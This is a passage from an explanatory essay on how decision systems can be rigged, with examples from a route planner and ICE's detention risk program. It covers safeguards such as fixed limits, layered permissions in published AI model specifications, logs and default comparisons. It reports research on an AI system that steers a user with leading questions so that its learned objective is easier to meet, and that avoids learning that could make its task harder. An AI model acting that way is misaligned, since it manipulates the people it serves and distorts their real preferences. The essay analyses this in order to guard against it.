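Suppose the cyclist would give speed a weight of 0.45 if asked a neutral question. Route C would then score highest, at 0.585. But if the planner first asks "Do you want to be late for work?", the cyclist gives speed a weight of 0.9, and route A scores 0.83. The planner's score has risen by almost half, but the cyclist is worse off than with C, because A scores only 0.515 under the weights from the neutral question.

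In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study this problem for a system that learns its objective while pursuing it. They call a learning process riggable if the system can push it, on average, towards an objective that is easier to achieve. The process in the example is riggable because the average weight that the planner learns depends on which question it asks.

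Such a system may even choose something that is worse by every objective it could have learned. If the leading question came with a sales pitch that took enough of the cyclist's time to lower every route's speed score by 0.05, the planner would still get 0.785 from route A, above 0.585. Yet taking route A without the pitch would have been better whatever the weight on speed. Armstrong and colleagues also show that a system may avoid learning because the answer could make its task harder.

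Armstrong and colleagues' solution is to make the objective depend on facts the system can discover but not alter. For example, the planner could aim for the weights the cyclist would have given to a neutral question last Monday. Today's question may reveal those weights well or badly, but it can't change them. They call such a process uninfluenceable and prove that it is never riggable.

This rule works best when the cyclist already had a definite weight for the planner to discover. If people partly construct their priorities as they answer, as some psychologists believe, there may have been no such weight last Monday. The rule would also make the planner ignore changes of mind that the cyclist would welcome, such as caring more about safety after seeing accurate crash figures. Someone other than the planner should decide which influences count as information and which as pressure.

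### Safeguards

The most direct safeguard is a limit that the operator cannot edit, such as a rule that fixes the list of criteria before anyone scores the routes. That rule would have stopped the city official, but it would also stop people from adding a quality they forgot. A softer rule would allow late additions but require the operator to apply them to past and future decisions. A criterion invented for one route will often give odd results on others, though this check does not help with a decision that happens only once.

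For ICE, the limit might require that the program always be able to recommend every outcome the law allows. This would not guarantee any releases, because ICE could still raise everyone's risk scores. But ICE would then have to claim that those people were dangerous or likely to flee, and outsiders can check that claim against what happens to people who are released.

#### Who may change what

Layered permissions give different people different editing powers. The companies behind two of the main AI models have published such arrangements. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its late 2025 form, ranks instructions by authority. No one can override its top-level rules through a prompt. The next level contains rules that only OpenAI can change, followed by instructions from businesses that build products on the model, then instructions from users, and finally defaults, such as tone, that are easily overridden.

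Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also has a few absolute prohibitions. Within those limits, a business can change Claude's default behavior, restrict what users may change, or give users more freedom, up to the business's own level. The constitution puts more emphasis on what a business may not do to its users. A business can narrow the help Claude gives but cannot turn Claude against users' basic interests. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why.

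That last rule is close to what ICE's officers were missing. Under the 2022 settlement, the New York office had to tell them that the program could not recommend release on its own, but that release was always available for the people the settlement covered. But both companies' arrangements rely on a trained model following written rules, which is less dependable than a limit in ordinary software. They also mostly cover businesses and users. A detainee whose future depends on a recommendation to someone else is neither, and has to rely on the more general rules against causing harm.

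#### Records and disclosure

A log should show who made each edit, when, why, and whether they had already seen the results. ICE kept records of its changes, and Evans and Koulish count 19 versions of the program. But the records they received contained no evidence to support the changes, and nobody outside the agency could read them without a lawsuit.

ICE gave the people it detained a form that gave its decision but left out their risk levels and the program's recommendation, according to an NYCLU lawyer quoted by The Intercept. Immigration judges, who can review these decisions, did not see the program's results either. Someone the program had rated low on both risks could have used that rating at a hearing. According to the lawsuit, judges in New York granted bond to about 40% of the people who got a hearing, often after weeks or months in jail.

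The settlement improved this somewhat. Officers had to fill in a worksheet for each person, and the office had to send these to the plaintiffs' lawyers every month. Every three months it also had to send data on each case, including the risk scores, the program's recommendation, and whether the officer and supervisor agreed. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* reports that ICE's own data showed the no-release policy had continued. The reports exposed the problem, but three years passed before the lawyers returned to court.

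#### The default result beside the edited one

A system can also show what it would have recommended without the edit. Readers of the city's report would then see that A and C tie at 0.55 under the default weights, and that B wins only after the official adds the cycle network. They could then judge whether the network should decide the result.

For a program that handles thousands of cases, the comparison should cover all of them. An officer who sees one recommendation change from "release" to "detain" may assume there is a good reason, but that is much harder to assume after reading that an update changed thousands of recommendations, all towards detention.

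The weak point is the choice of default. If ICE had compared the 2017 version with the one before it, the earlier version would have looked neutral, even though it already lacked the bond recommendation and most of the flight-risk factors. A comparison with the original 2013 version would have revealed more. But someone chose that version too, and Evans and Koulish think it was compromised from the start.

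### Do fixed limits only move the power?

If operators cannot edit certain limits, whoever sets them, usually the developer, can still use them to force results, and on a larger scale. BikeButler's designers removed highways from the map for every cyclist. ICE's edit had the same effect on its officers, who had no control that could bring "release" back. It changed decisions across the country in a day, which no single officer could have done.

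The objection is partly right, and it is a reason not to leave the limits to the developer's discretion. But moving power from operators to developers can still help. A limit set in advance for all cases is hard to use to favor one route or one person, because its author does not know whom it will affect. It also gives critics one rule to examine instead of thousands of edits. Both advantages depend on the limit being public and hard to change quietly, so developers should follow the same safeguards as operators. They should log each update, give reasons for it, and compare results before and after.

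Limits can also come from outside the program. Congress and the courts required ICE to consider each person individually. That requirement was not enough in New York, where the office released a smaller share of people after the settlement than before it. The judge responded in 2025 by ordering ICE to work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and extending the monitoring by a day for every day the office fails to comply.
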